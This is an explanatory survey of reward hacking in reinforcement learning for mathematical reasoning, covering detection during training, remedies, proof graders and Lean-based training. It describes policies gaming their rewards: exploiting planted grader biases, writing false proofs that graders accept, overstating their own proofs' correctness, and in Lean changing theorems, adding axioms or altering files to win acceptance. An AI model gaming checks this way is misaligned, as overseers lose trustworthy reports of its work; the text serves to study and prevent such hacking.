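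A training run that shows no reward hacking at first may still develop it later. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted known biases by adding a bonus to responses that contained a chosen feature, such as certain words or self-praise. The policy exploited the bonus in six of eight set-ups, starting between step 68 and step 478. Exploitation generally began earlier when the feature already tended to appear in good answers, since training reinforced both together. Self-praise, which was at first more common in poor answers, took the longest to be exploited. In mathematics, tidy layout might be exploited early if good answers already tend to have it.

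### Catching it during training

The following procedure combines the methods from these studies.

1. **Hold out a stronger checker.** Choose one from a different model family and never use it for the reward. Auditing the training judge before the run can expose some weaknesses while they are still cheap to fix.
2. **Compare the two rewards at every checkpoint.** Huang and colleagues sampled 1,000 training problems each time. If the checkers disagree on 10% of responses, the sampling error of the gap is about one percentage point, so a steady widening soon stands out.
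3. **Examine newly accepted work separately.** Old successes can hide new exploits in the average. Measure how much of what the training checker has begun to accept since the last checkpoint the stronger checker rejects, as Mahmoud and colleagues did.
4. **Regrade with quoted evidence.** In their final evaluation, Wang, Shi and colleagues required the grader to quote the passage that met each content criterion, then checked the quotation against the response. This catches claims with nothing behind them. It will not catch a false step that the grader quotes approvingly.
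5. **Have people read a random sample of accepted outputs.** If 5% contain an exploit, 60 outputs will include at least one about 95% of the time. At 1%, the same assurance takes about 300.
6. **Log the gradient norm, the overall size of each update's gradient.** Moya and colleagues cite theory by Ackermann and colleagues that links flatter regions of the training objective to more accurate rewards. A sharp rise is therefore a reason to inspect outputs. It is not proof of hacking, because in Moya and colleagues' idealised model the speed at which acceptance rises equals the squared gradient norm, whether the new acceptances are right or wrong.

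Mahmoud and colleagues also found a signal that needs no outside judge during the run. They sampled responses from the policy with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less likely the same responses were without the rubric. In all four main runs, this gap was smallest within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's reward. The weak grader's reward kept rising after that peak.

Another option is to have a language model search the training logs. The agent built by Wang, Hao and colleagues compared early and late responses, proposed possible shortcuts and counted how often each appeared. It detected the hacking in all six runs and placed its start close to the reference point in most of them. Two monitors that judged each step separately missed the hacking in three runs. The agent's success does not contradict the limit that Moya and colleagues proved, because the agent read the responses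 and the rubric and could use its own knowledge of the task. Because all six runs contained hacking, the test did not measure how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

### Remedies and their measured effects

Moya and colleagues' method uses an audit to determine whether accepted responses are correct. Each training update then subtracts the direction that would make the errors found in the audit more likely. A further adjustment, called projection, removes the part of this correction that would change overall acceptance. The table gives results on the digit task.

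| Training | Audits per run | Correct | Accepted but wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | – | 30.5% | 39.1% |
| GRPO | 0 | 2.2% | 97.2% |
| GRPO with correction, every accepted response audited | 293 | 97.2% | 1.7% |
| GRPO with correction, a quarter audited | 72 | 95.2% | 4.4% |

Projection sped up learning but did not improve the final result. With a quarter of responses audited, the version without projection finished at 96.1%. Most of the benefit comes from the audits, and the results do not include the obvious alternative of giving audited errors a reward of zero and continuing with GRPO. The audits were free of mistakes, and the task had one main exploit. Human audits of difficult proofs would be slower and less reliable.

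For matching final answers, a checker that gives its verdict without writing out its reasoning may be safer. One such checker, xVerify-3B, accepted at most 1.1% of the manipulative answers in each of the six main categories. When Huang and colleagues used it in training after the matching program, the reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout. The policy reached 21.7% on AIME 2024, slightly above the 20.4% of the best earlier run on DeepScaleR. A model from the same family with half a billion parameters also resisted the manipulative answers, so size is unlikely to explain the difference. However, the training result comes from a single run, and a checker that must follow a long proof may need to write out its reasoning.

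How a policy is trained before reinforcement learning can also matter. Wang, Shi and colleagues replaced imitation of complete teacher answers with on-policy distillation, in which the policy writes its own answers and learns to match the teacher's probabilities for each next token. After the same reinforcement learning, the keyword search flagged only 1.7% of responses, and regrading lowered the score only from 0.894 to 0.889. The advantage was much smaller in the final comparison with quoted evidence, where the seven-billion-parameter models scored 0.829 with distillation and 0.815 with imitation. The severe hacking may therefore not have affected every run or checkpoint.

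Ackermann and colleagues propose gradient regularisation, which penalises large gradients to steer training towards flatter regions. It works without correctness labels, so it cannot distinguish a correct response from an error that earns the same reward. In one of Moya and colleagues' simulations, accepted errors kept growing under gradient regularisation, while the audit correction reduced them. This narrow test does not rule out a benefit when rewards are more accurate in flatter regions.

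If none of these remedies is available, the developer can stop training early and keep the checkpoint that the held-out checker scores highest. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run with the weak grader, the score on HealthBench, a separate medical test, peaked at step 200. By step 450 the policy had lost a quarter of its HealthBench gain, although its training reward was still rising.

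## Training for written proofs with no final answer

A problem that asks for a proof usually has no final answer to match, so the reward has to come from a proof grader, a language model that reads a written proof and scores it. Like a human reader, a proof grader can accept a false step that sounds right. The developer has to decide where to get the grader's training labels and how to stop the prover (the policy that writes the proofs) from learning to make errors the grader misses.

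### Training a grader on expert scores

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, describe a grader and a prover that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained together. They collected 17,503 contest problems and had an earlier DeepSeek model write and repeatedly revise proofs. Mathematical experts then scored a sample of the proofs:

- **1:** complete, with every step justified
- **0.5:** sound overall, but with minor errors or missing details
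- **0:** a fatal error or a serious gap

A proof scores 1 only if it also proves any published result it relies on, so the prover can't fill a gap with a citation.

The grader sees the problem and the proof but no reference solution. It writes an analysis of any errors and then predicts the score. If the expert's score is s and the prediction is s′, the grader earns

reward = 1 − |s′ − s|

or nothing if its output has the wrong format. This reward favours the middle score when the grader is unsure. If 0 and 1 are each 40% likely and 0.5 is 20% likely, predicting 0.5 earns 0.6 on average, while predicting 0 or 1 earns 0.5.

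The reward also doesn't depend on the grader's written analysis. Suppose a proof wrongly assumes that every bounded sequence converges, and the expert gives it 0. A grader that misses this error, wrongly reports that the base case is missing, and predicts 0 still gets the full reward. A prover that revised its proof in response would change the base case unnecessarily and leave the false assumption in place.

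### Checking the grader's criticisms

To close this gap, Shao and colleagues had experts rate the grader's analyses on the same three-level scale, then trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to predict the ratings. It checks whether the reported errors exist and whether they justify the score. The grader's new reward is the old one multiplied by the meta-verifier's rating, so an analysis that gives the correct score but reports a wholly invented error now gets no reward.

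The average rating of the grader's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores stayed equally accurate. The meta-verifier gave these ratings, and its approval was also part of the training reward, so some of the rise may reflect the grader learning to write analyses that the meta-verifier rates highly. Lai and colleagues' method for preference judges, described earlier, also required a second model to accept the explanation, but that method improved accuracy too.

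Meta-verification works because confirming a reported error is easier than finding one. It helps less with errors the grader misses. If the grader overlooks a fatal flaw and gives the proof a score of 1, there is no reported error to check, and only the expert's score can penalise the mistake.

*AdvancedMathBench* (2026) uses a similar reward but has the meta-verifier compare each analysis with the experts' findings. Its grader reads each proof eight times and accepts it only if it passes all eight times. On a held-out set, the grader scored 82.1 on a measure the paper calls Rough F1, well above GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting.

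### Rewarding the proof and the self-assessment

When Shao and colleagues asked the prover to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the separate grader easily found flaws. They therefore rewarded it for both parts:

R = 0.76 · s + 0.24 · (1 − |s′ − s|) · m

Here s is the grader's score for the proof, s′ is the score the prover gives its own proof, and m is the meta-verifier's rating of the prover's self-assessment. The table gives the reward when the meta-verifier rates the self-assessment as sound (m = 1).

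| Grader's score for the proof | Prover claims 1 | Prover claims 0.5 | Prover claims 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **1.00** | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | **0.62** | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.12 | **0.24** |

In every row, the accurate claim scores highest. A correct proof that the prover rates as correct scores 1, a failed proof it rates as failed scores 0.24, and a failed proof it rates as correct scores 0. The prover does best by finding and fixing its errors before it answers.

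"Accurate" here means agreeing with the grader. Suppose the grader gives a certain kind of wrong proof a score of 1 with probability f, and otherwise 0. With m still at 1, the average reward is f for claiming that such a proof is correct and 0.24 + 0.52f for admitting that it fails, so the false claim gets the higher reward once f exceeds 50%. A wrong proof that the grader accepts can get a reward of up to 1, about four times the reward for a rejected proof whose failure is admitted. The self-assessment term therefore discourages false claims of correctness when the grader usually catches the error, but not when it usually misses it.

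### Labelling new proofs by repeated checks

As the prover improved, its errors became subtler and experts took longer to find them. Shao and colleagues gradually replaced the experts with an automatic procedure:

1. The grader writes n independent analyses of a proof.
2. For each analysis that reports an error, the model runs m meta-verifications. The analysis counts as valid if most of them confirm it.
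3. If at least k of the analyses with the lowest score are valid, that score becomes the label. If no valid error turns up at all, the label is 1. Otherwise, the developers discard the proof or send it to an expert.

If a single analysis has a 10% chance of finding a certain flaw, at least one of 64 independent analyses will find it 99.9% of the time. But if each analysis of a correct proof has a 5% chance of reporting a nonexistent error, at least one of 64 will do so 96% of the time, which is why the second step is necessary.

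Repeated grading doesn't help if the grader never detects a flaw, and the procedure then labels the proof as correct. Such flaws could persist because each new prover started from the grader's parameters, and the next grader started from a model that combined proving and grading skills. DeepSeek used no human labels in the last two training rounds, but Shao and colleagues report that the automatic labels agreed well with experts' judgments in quality checks.

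### Which results experts marked

| Test | Result | Marked by |
|---|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) 2025 | 5 of 6 problems solved | Experts |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6 solved, partial credit on another | Experts |
| Putnam 2024 (North American undergraduates) | 118 of 120 points | Experts |
| IMO-ProofBench, 60 problems | Ahead of Google DeepMind's Deep Think (IMO Gold) on the easier half, competitive on the harder half | DeepSeek's experts |
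| 91 problems at the level of China's high-school league | Ahead of GPT-5-Thinking-High and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all five subjects | The model's own grader |
| 31 problems from the IMO 2024 shortlist | Proofs improved with more rounds of revision | The model's own grader |

The last two results are weaker evidence because the grader that scored them also supplied the training reward, and the comparison models were not trained with that reward.

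The contest results are for the model combined with a large search. The search began with 64 proofs per problem and 64 analyses of each proof, then revised the best proofs until one passed all 64 analyses or 16 rounds had passed. Every problem the experts counted as fully solved had a proof that passed all 64, so the grader's unanimous approval was a good sign of correctness on these contests.

### Step labels from Lean

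*LeanPRM* (October 2026) trains a prose grader on step labels from Lean. For each of about 17,800 theorem statements, a Claude model wrote a proof in numbered steps, pairing each sentence of ordinary mathematics with the Lean command that carries it out. The model never saw Lean's responses, because it might have used them to repair its mistakes. It also was not asked to make mistakes, so the errors come from genuine attempts.

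Lean then checked the commands in order. Steps before the first failure counted as correct, and the failing step and all later ones as incorrect. A second model call classified the failure as an error in the mathematics or only in the Lean code, and tried once to repair the code. It also discarded proofs whose prose and code disagreed. After further filtering, 10,634 proofs remained (6,370 correct and 4,264 incorrect), with about 152,000 step labels and no human annotation.

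For a proof that contains an error, the grader's reward is

r = 0.7 · R_c · R_i + 0.3 if its overall verdict is right

where R_c is the share of correct steps that it labels correct, and R_i is the share of incorrect steps that it labels incorrect. Suppose the last two of six steps are incorrect. A grader that flags only the sixth earns 0.7 × 1 × 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.65. Flagging every step earns 0.3, and flagging none earns 0. Inventing an error in the wrong place no longer earns full reward, although the grader can still flag the right step for a bad reason.

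The developers trained one copy of Qwen3-4B on these labels and another on PRM800K, the collection of human step labels, using the same number of updates for each. The tests use different measures, so scores can be compared only within a row.

| Test | Before training | Trained on PRM800K | Trained on LeanPRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeanPRM-Bench | 48.2 | 60.3 | 74.7 |
| Hard2Verify | 37.1 | 63.1 | 72.8 |
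| IMO-GradingBench | 53.8 | 57.0 | 66.4 |
| PRMBench | 42.5 | 43.3 | 47.4 |
| ProcessBench | 74.3 | 83.0 | 74.9 |

LeanPRM-Bench comes from the same pipeline as the training data, so the large gain on it partly reflects the pipeline's conventions. For example, the pipeline marks a proof that stops before its conclusion as incorrect at its last step. Different conventions may also explain the lower score on ProcessBench, where a missing justification counts as an error only if it affects the validity of the solution. The developers favour this explanation but have not tested it. ProcessBench also contains short solutions like those in PRM800K.

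The gains on the other three tests are better evidence, but they don't show that Lean's labels are more accurate than human ones. The *LeanPRM* grader may have done better because it trained on proofs rather than short solutions. To separate the two effects, someone would need to train a grader on the same proofs with labels from another source.

An audit of the negative labels gives more reason for doubt. The developers had Claude Opus 5 examine flagged steps without seeing the labels. In each of the two largest classes of mathematical error, unjustified assumptions and invalid inequality bounds, it judged 13 of 30 flagged steps to be sound. The developers attribute most of these to correct steps whose Lean code failed for formal reasons. With only 30 steps per class, the true share of sound steps in each could plausibly be anywhere from 27% to 61%, and Claude may have misjudged some steps.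 The positive labels look much more accurate, since only 1 of 52 proofs labelled correct was disputed in an earlier audit. If used as a reward, a grader trained on these labels would probably be more likely to reject sound steps than to approve false ones.

The better test scores have so far led to only a small practical gain. When choosing among 16 proofs of an olympiad problem, the *LeanPRM* grader picked one that people had judged fully correct in 35.9% of trials, compared with 33.2% for the PRM800K grader and 32.4% for a random choice. *LeanPRM* suggests using such graders to reward provers but does not do so.

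### Labels from models that agree

In *ProofVerifier*, first titled Proof-RM, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had language models label the proofs and people decide which labels to trust. They varied the source of the problem, the model that wrote the proof and the way it was written. A model might prove the statement from scratch, rephrase a reference proof, or fill in key steps that the researchers had removed. Filling in steps produced the subtlest errors, because the surrounding text was still a good proof.

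Three models judged each proof five times in total, and the researchers kept it only if all five verdicts agreed. People then audited each slice (a combination of source, method and model) in three rounds. The researchers discarded a slice if agreement between the people and the models was below 75% in the first round, 80% in the second or 90% in the third. They accepted 18 of 30 slices, with average agreement of 94.3%. The audit took under 100 hours, compared with an estimated 1,200 or more for labelling everything by hand. The final set has 20,904 proofs, including some written by people and 1,489 deliberately worthless ones.

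Requiring the models to agree makes the labels more reliable, but it removes the proofs that were hard for them to judge, and a grader might learn the most from those. Errors that all three models miss also remain unless the audit catches them.

Yang and colleagues trained their grader with a relative of GRPO and rewarded it only for the right verdict, which caused problems with response length. Early in training, the grader tended to accept proofs in a few words but needed many more to explain a rejection. GRPO gives short and long responses equal total weight, which reinforced the brief acceptances. Giving every token equal weight instead led to long, repetitive responses. The researchers combined the two methods, with 60% of the weight on GRPO's method. If one response has 100 tokens and another has 900, the longer one accounts for 50% of the update under GRPO's method, 90% under equal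 token weighting, and 66% under the mixture.

The other problem was that garbled reasoning sometimes ended in the right verdict and earned a reward. Left unchecked, this could make training collapse within five to ten steps. A separate model therefore checked each response for repetition and other oddities, and withheld the reward from any it flagged. In one sampled period, it flagged 0.6% to 2.0% of responses.

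| Model size | Accuracy before training | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 71.6% | 76.8% |
| 14 billion | 71.9% | 79.0% |
| 32 billion | 72.5% | 82.4% |

The test set contains 141 proofs that people labelled correct and 97 that they labelled incorrect, so accepting every proof would score 59%. The smallest model erred mostly by accepting incorrect proofs. It rejected 56% to 62% of them, depending on the kind of error, which implies that it accepted about 43% of incorrect proofs but rejected only about 10% of correct ones. A prover trained against it could therefore find many wrong arguments that it would accept.

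The grader's accuracy also depended on writing style. It scored 68.5% on versions of the test set written like textbooks, 67.5% on versions written like research articles, and 58.2% on versions written like forum posts. If the rewriting left the mathematics unchanged, its grades depended on presentation as well as correctness. Yang and colleagues used their graders to choose among finished proofs and left training provers to future work.

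### Marking schemes for each problem

Another approach is to tell the grader what to look for. *QED-Nano* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) trained a prover with only four billion parameters on about 5,000 olympiad-style problems. For each problem, Gemini 3 Pro wrote a marking scheme worth seven points, listing intermediate results that earn credit and common mistakes that earn none. A much smaller model, GPT-OSS-20B, used the scheme to grade proofs during GRPO training.

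To choose instructions for the grader, the team compared the grader's marks with human marks for 438 solutions to 22 problems. They measured each mark relative to the average for its problem, since leniency that raises every mark equally doesn't affect GRPO. With the best instructions, which required strict adherence to the marking scheme, the grader still differed from people by an average of 1.21 points out of seven, compared with up to 1.57 for other instructions.

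The prover first imitated proofs by DeepSeekMath-V2, then trained with the marking schemes. Gemini 3 Pro marked both tests.

| Stage | IMO-ProofBench | ProofBench |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 20.4% | 19.5% |
| After imitation | 39.5% | 33.3% |
| After reinforcement learning | 40.0% | 44.9% |
| With a large search at test time | 56.9% | 62.6% |

On IMO-ProofBench, imitation produced almost all of the gain from training, while on ProofBench, reinforcement learning added 11.6 points. But after imitation, the model often copied the surface form of long proofs and repeated itself until it ran out of space, especially when an attempt was failing. Reinforcement learning reduced this behavior.

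Because Gemini 3 Pro wrote the training schemes and marked the tests, the gains could partly reflect its preferences. An experienced evaluator on the team reviewed a sample and agreed with Gemini's marks on most problems, though Gemini's were sometimes slightly higher. The only large disagreement was over a long calculation for an IMO 2025 problem, in which the evaluator found an algebraic error and too many gaps. The evaluator saw no clear reward hacking. This check is reassuring, but it is weaker evidence than a full, independent review would be.

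*Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling* (2026) describes training another prover, with DeepSeekMath-V2 scoring each proof 0 or 1. Its developers considered this reward closer to their goal than answer matching, but also more compute-intensive and easier to exploit. To keep the prover from gaining by confusing the grader, they replaced malformed or highly repetitive outputs with a fixed fallback answer before grading, though this kind of filter can't catch a well-written false proof.

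### Comparing the designs

| Design | Source of truth | Main cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMath-V2 | Expert scores, later the model's own repeated checks | Experts at first, then many analyses per proof | The prover and grader may miss the same errors |
| LeanPRM | Lean's verdict on paired code, sorted by a model | Two or more model calls per theorem | Many flagged steps may be sound |
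| ProofVerifier | Agreement among three models, audited by people | Five judgments per proof and under 100 hours of auditing | Disputed proofs drop out, and the smallest grader accepts many wrong ones |
| QED-Nano | Marking schemes written by a stronger model | One scheme per problem, then a small grader for each proof | The scheme may be wrong or incomplete |

Only Lean checks proofs without relying on a reader's judgment, but a model still has to determine whether a failure comes from the mathematics or the code. Expert time is most useful for checking where automatic labels fail, as Yang and colleagues did with slices. The published scores cannot be used to rank these graders because each project used its own test set and base models.

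### Official marks at the 2026 olympiad

The strongest independent test of an open prover so far is IMO 2026, where official graders marked an entry by NVIDIA. In *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of Nemotron 3 Ultra, a 550-billion-parameter model. One learned to imitate 414,890 examples of writing, revising and grading proofs. The other used reinforcement learning on 9,597 problems that the original model had solved in one to three of four attempts, as judged by a DeepSeek model. Its reward followed DeepSeekMath-V2 but dropped the self-assessment term, so a failed proof received no reward even if the prover reported that it had failed.

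At the contest, the original model and the two trained versions wrote proofs. The trained versions also graded them, and the system accepted a proof only if all 16 of their grades were full marks. The run used about 4,800 GPU-hours. The system scored 30 of 42 points, one above the gold-medal cutoff, with full marks on four problems and one point on each of the other two.

The system's own graders had estimated about 32 points, and so did a separate jury of GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 that marked the proofs afterwards. The whole difference from the official score came from the two problems on which the official graders gave one point each. The previous section recommended holding out a stronger checker from another model family, but here three such models overrated the same proofs as the system's own graders did. A developer therefore also needs people to read some of the proofs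 that every model accepts.

The official marks apply to the whole system and don't show how much the training added. On 30 development problems worth 210 points, the model jury gave the original model 162, the imitation version 165 and the reinforcement learning version 180. Each version graded its own proofs during the search, so some of the gain may come from better self-grading.

Moshkov and colleagues also measured how strict each grader was on 300 difficult proofs, counting a proof as correct if the jury gave it full marks. The last two columns of the table apply the graders' error rates to a prover that succeeds 5% of the time and trains with groups of 16 proofs.

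| Grader, and full marks needed | Incorrect proofs accepted | Correct proofs rejected | Accepted proofs that are correct | Groups with no accepted proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, 8 of 8 | 31.6% | 22.8% | 11% | 0.1% |
| Reinforcement learning version, 8 of 8 | 12.4% | 64.2% | 13% | 10% |
| Imitation version, 8 of 8 | 4.5% | 69.1% | 27% | 38% |
| Both trained versions, 12 of 16 | 25.4% | 30.9% | 13% | 0.6% |
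| Both trained versions, 16 of 16 | 1.1% | 81.3% | 47% | 73% |

The strictest rule suits a search, because a rejected proof stays in the pool and the system can revise or even submit it later. In training with accept-or-reject rewards, the same rule would leave 73% of groups with nothing to learn from. The most lenient grader would nearly always provide a signal, but about nine in ten of the proofs it rewarded would be wrong. Easier problems help with both the missing signal and the wrong rewards. If the prover succeeded 25% of the time, 85% of the proofs accepted under the strictest rule would be correct, and only 40% of groups would have no accepted proofs. The grader error rates behind these estimates come from proofs chosen to be hard to judge, so a grader would probably do better on ordinary samples.

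Strictness could not remove every error. Of the 25 proofs that the system accepted on the development problems, the jury gave 23 full marks and one 6 out of 7. The last got 0 because it used an invalid symmetry argument and a counterexample refutes its answer. Each of the three versions of the model had graded that proof eight times, and they gave it full marks all 24 times.

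## Training with a proof assistant

The invalid symmetry argument that passed all 24 gradings would not have passed a proof assistant. Lean, the proof assistant used in the studies below, checks every inference against fixed logical rules, so fluent writing does not affect the result. But a person or model has to write both the theorem and the proof in Lean's formal language. A developer who trains with Lean must make sure that the formal theorem means the same thing as the original problem, and that the policy cannot get a proof accepted without proving the theorem.

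### A three-line proof

This is a complete Lean proof that the sum of two even numbers is even:

```
theorem even_sum (m n : ℕ) : 2 ∣ 2 * m + 2 * n := by
  rw [← Nat.mul_add]
  exact Nat.dvd_mul_right 2 (m + n)
```

The first line states the theorem that 2 divides 2m + 2n for all natural numbers m and n. The other two lines are tactics, commands that change what remains to be proved. In Lean, each statement that remains to be proved is called a goal.

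| After line | Remaining goal |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 divides 2m + 2n |
| 2 | 2 divides 2(m + n) |
| 3 | None |

Line 2 applies the distributive law, and line 3 uses a library theorem that every number divides its own multiples. When no goals remain, Lean assembles the tactics' work into one formal proof and passes it to the kernel, a small program that checks the whole proof using basic rules. Tactics can be large and complicated, but if one produces an invalid step, the kernel should reject the result.

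Suppose line 3 had instead cited the theorem that 2 divides (m + n) × 2. A human reader would accept this, but Lean would report an error because the factors are in the wrong order. A rejected proof can therefore contain sound mathematics, as the audit of *LeanPRM*'s labels suggested.

A proof assistant's acceptance of a proof certifies that the formal statement follows from the axioms. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* lists three problems that acceptance does not rule out. A file can add its own axioms and so assume something instead of proving it. It can contain shortcuts, such as a placeholder for a missing proof or a tactic that relies on the compiler as well as the kernel. And the formal statement may not mean what its title claims. A command that lists a theorem's axioms shows any that were added, but a person has to judge the meaning.

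### Preferences between tactics

Lean's proof checks can supply preference pairs for DPO. *CuDIP* (Shi, Zuo and colleagues, 2025) pairs tactics instead of whole proofs. For each goal, the current prover proposes several tactics, and a tree search tries several times to finish the proof from each one. A tactic's score is the share of attempts that succeed. If one tactic leads to a finished proof in 6 of 8 attempts and another in 1 of 8, their scores are 0.75 and 0.125. The two tactics form a pair if the gap between their scores is larger than a set threshold.

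This resembles Math-Shepherd's method of labelling steps, except that a false step never gets credit, because every successful attempt in Lean is a valid proof. A step can still score low just because the prover was too weak to finish the proof.

Because the searches are slow, Shi and colleagues ran them on only part of the data and trained another model to predict the remaining scores. This reintroduces some labelling error. They started with goals near the end of known proofs, then moved to goals further from the end, and sampled new tactics from the latest prover in each round. The final prover solved 38.5% of the olympiad-level theorems in miniF2F and 12.7% of the university-level theorems in ProofNet.

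*Local Look-Ahead Guidance via Verifier-in-the-Loop for Automated Theorem Proving* (Rajaee, Pratik and colleagues, 2025) trains ReProver with a reward that looks only one step ahead. ReProver, an existing model, often failed because it wrote tactics that Lean could not apply. The reward is negative for an invalid tactic and positive for an applicable one, and it also depends on how many goals remain. Computing it takes less computation because the proof doesn't have to be finished. But the number of goals is a rough measure of progress. Induction, for example, replaces one goal with two, so rewarding fewer goals could discourage a step that the proof needs.

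Rajaee and colleagues report that training on a fixed set of good and bad tactics was ineffective and that online training with GRPO was crucial. This is compatible with *CuDIP*, which did not use a fixed set of pairs. Pang and colleagues, working with prose solutions, also got better results with newly sampled pairs.

### Rewards for whole proofs and for their parts

The simplest reward for GRPO is 1 if Lean accepts the whole proof and 0 otherwise. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (Kim and Yun, 2026) adds a reward for each tactic. If Lean rejects a proof, the tactics before the first error get one score, and the failing tactic and everything after it get another. Each tactic's advantage is its score minus the share of proofs in the group that Lean accepted. GRPO adds this advantage to the usual whole-proof advantage, but only at the tactic's first token.

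Suppose Lean accepts two of eight proofs, and the developer gives every tactic in an accepted proof a score of 1. In a rejected proof, sound tactics score 0.5 and the rest score 0.

| Tactic | Advantage from the whole proof | Advantage from the tactic | Total on its first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any tactic in an accepted proof | +1.73 | +0.75 | +2.48 |
| Sound tactic before the first error | −0.58 | +0.25 | −0.33 |
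| Failing tactic, or any later one | −0.58 | −0.25 | −0.83 |

Training still discourages the sound tactics at the start of a failed proof, but less than it discourages the error. This difference matters most when Lean rejects all eight proofs, because the whole-proof advantages are then zero but the sound tactics still receive +0.5.

That signal also has a weakness, because Lean can confirm that a tactic is valid but not that it brings the proof closer to completion. On problems the policy never solves, these scores would reinforce valid but useless tactics, and may teach the policy to use them. Padding a proof does not raise a total, however, because the method does not add up the scores as Gao and colleagues' early reward did.

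The table compares models before and after each kind of training, using results that Kim and Yun list. The whole-proof result is for DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, which DeepSeek trained with GRPO. All models have seven billion parameters. A theorem counts as solved if any attempt succeeds.

| Starting model | Reward | miniF2F, 32 attempts | miniF2F, 64 attempts | ProofNet, 32 attempts | ProofNet, 64 attempts |
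|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT | Whole proof | 46.2% to 48.0% | 47.5% to 48.8% | 14.3% to 16.0% | 15.1% to 17.4% |
| STP-Lean | Whole proof and tactics | 55.9% to 57.1% | 56.7% to 59.2% | 17.2% to 18.6% | 19.1% to 19.0% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 with STP | Whole proof and tactics | 54.9% to 56.3% | 57.2% to 57.8% | 16.8% to 17.6% | 17.7% to 18.5% |

Most of the gains are between one and two percentage points. The largest, 2.5 points, is about six of the 244 theorems in the miniF2F test set. After training, STP-Lean solved slightly more of miniF2F with 32 attempts than it had solved before with 64, so the training helped about as much as doubling the number of attempts. These before-and-after figures do not separate the effect of the tactic rewards from that of the whole-proof reward. When Kim and Yun compared the two approaches directly, adding tactic rewards worked better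 than using whole-proof rewards alone in most settings.

Wen, Liu and colleagues' objection about lucky answers does not apply to these results, because Lean accepts a guessed proof only if it is valid.

The models in the table are far behind current provers. The Meituan LongCat Team's *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026) describes a 560-billion-parameter model that solves 97.1% of miniF2F with 72 attempts per problem, which leaves little room for improvement on that test. The model solves 41.5% of PutnamBench, a harder set based on a university competition, with at most 220 attempts per problem.

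### Predicting Lean's verdict

Checking thousands of proofs in every training step takes time. *Learning Lean Feedback for Efficient Proof-Candidate Evaluation on GPUs* (Milikic, Bamas and colleagues, 2026) reports training runs in which 64 parallel Lean processes took about 420 seconds to check 1,024 proofs, or 40% of each step. The limit of 60 seconds per proof also caused some valid proofs to be rejected. When the researchers gave timed-out proofs more time, 58.1% of those that then received a verdict were valid.

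Two language models, trained on 4.84 million programs that Lean had already checked, predict what Lean would do. An eight-billion-parameter model gives a yes-or-no verdict. If the verdict is yes, a four-billion-parameter model predicts the goals and errors Lean would report. The system accepts a proof only if both models accept it.

On 68,932 proofs from three public provers, the system matched Lean's verdict 87.8% of the time. It accepted 97.4% of the valid proofs, which implies that it also accepted about 19% of the invalid ones. The share of accepted proofs that are invalid depends on how often the prover succeeds. Only 9% of the ProofNet proofs in this test were valid. At the same error rates, the system would accept about 88 valid proofs and 171 invalid ones out of 1,000 such proofs, so two-thirds of the proofs it accepted would be invalid.

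Milikic and colleagues therefore ran Lean and the models at the same time. After about 90 seconds, when the models had finished, they kept every verdict Lean had returned and used the models' predictions for the remaining proofs. This shortened each training step by about 31%. After one pass through the training problems, the prover solved 62.2% of miniF2F on the first attempt, compared with 62.4% when Lean supplied all the rewards. With 32 attempts, it solved 72.4%, compared with 71.3% when Lean supplied all the rewards. Using Lean alone with a limit of 13 seconds per proof, which took the same 90 seconds, gave worse results on both measures.

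One pass may be too short for the policy to find the predictor's weak points. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, that took hundreds of iterations. Here the developer can easily monitor the problem by taking a sample of the proofs the predictor expects Lean to accept and running them through Lean with a generous time limit.

### Statements that mean something else

Most training problems begin as ordinary text, and a model translates them into Lean. A small omission can change the problem completely. The twin prime conjecture is that there are infinitely many primes p for which p + 2 is also prime. A correct translation requires that for every number n there is such a prime p greater than n. If the model leaves out "greater than n", a single such prime is enough to prove the theorem, and Lean accepts a proof that uses only the pair 3 and 5.

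Mistranslation can also turn a true statement into a false one. A miniF2F exercise asks for a proof that x = 5 if 3/2/3 = x/10, which is true for real numbers. But if the translator declares x a natural number, Lean rounds each division down. Both sides then equal 0 for every x from 0 to 9, so the theorem is false and training cannot produce a proof.

False translations waste computation, but trivial ones are worse because they are easy to prove. Suppose 50 of 1,000 translations are trivial by mistake, and the prover solves 95% of these but only 10% of the faithful ones. It will produce about 48 proofs of the wrong theorems and 95 of the right ones, so the 5% of translations that are trivial will account for about a third of the accepted proofs.

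The pipeline in *LongCat-Flash-Prover* checks each translation in two ways. Lean first compiles the statement with the proof left blank, which catches errors in the code. A language model then compares the formal statement with the original problem and rejects the translation if the meaning has changed. If this comparison rejected 80% of the trivial translations in the example and 5% of the faithful ones, about a tenth of the accepted proofs would still prove the wrong theorem.

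When the prover fails on one translation, the pipeline tries others of the same problem. This gives it more chances to find a proof, but also makes it more likely to find a translation that is easier because it states a different problem. A model judges whether the meanings match, so a plausible but wrong translation can pass. But the model and anyone auditing it have far less to read than a proof grader does.

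Developers can add a test by asking the prover to derive a contradiction from a theorem's assumptions alone. If it succeeds, no case satisfies the assumptions, and the theorem is true only because it applies to nothing. It also makes sense for a person to read any supposedly hard problem that the prover solves in a line or two.

### Earning acceptance without a proof

Even with a faithful statement, a policy can learn to submit something other than a proof of it. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* describes several kinds of reward hacking:

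- changing the theorem or its conditions and proving the new version
- adding an axiom that supplies what the proof needs
- altering the surrounding file so that the theorem no longer means the same thing

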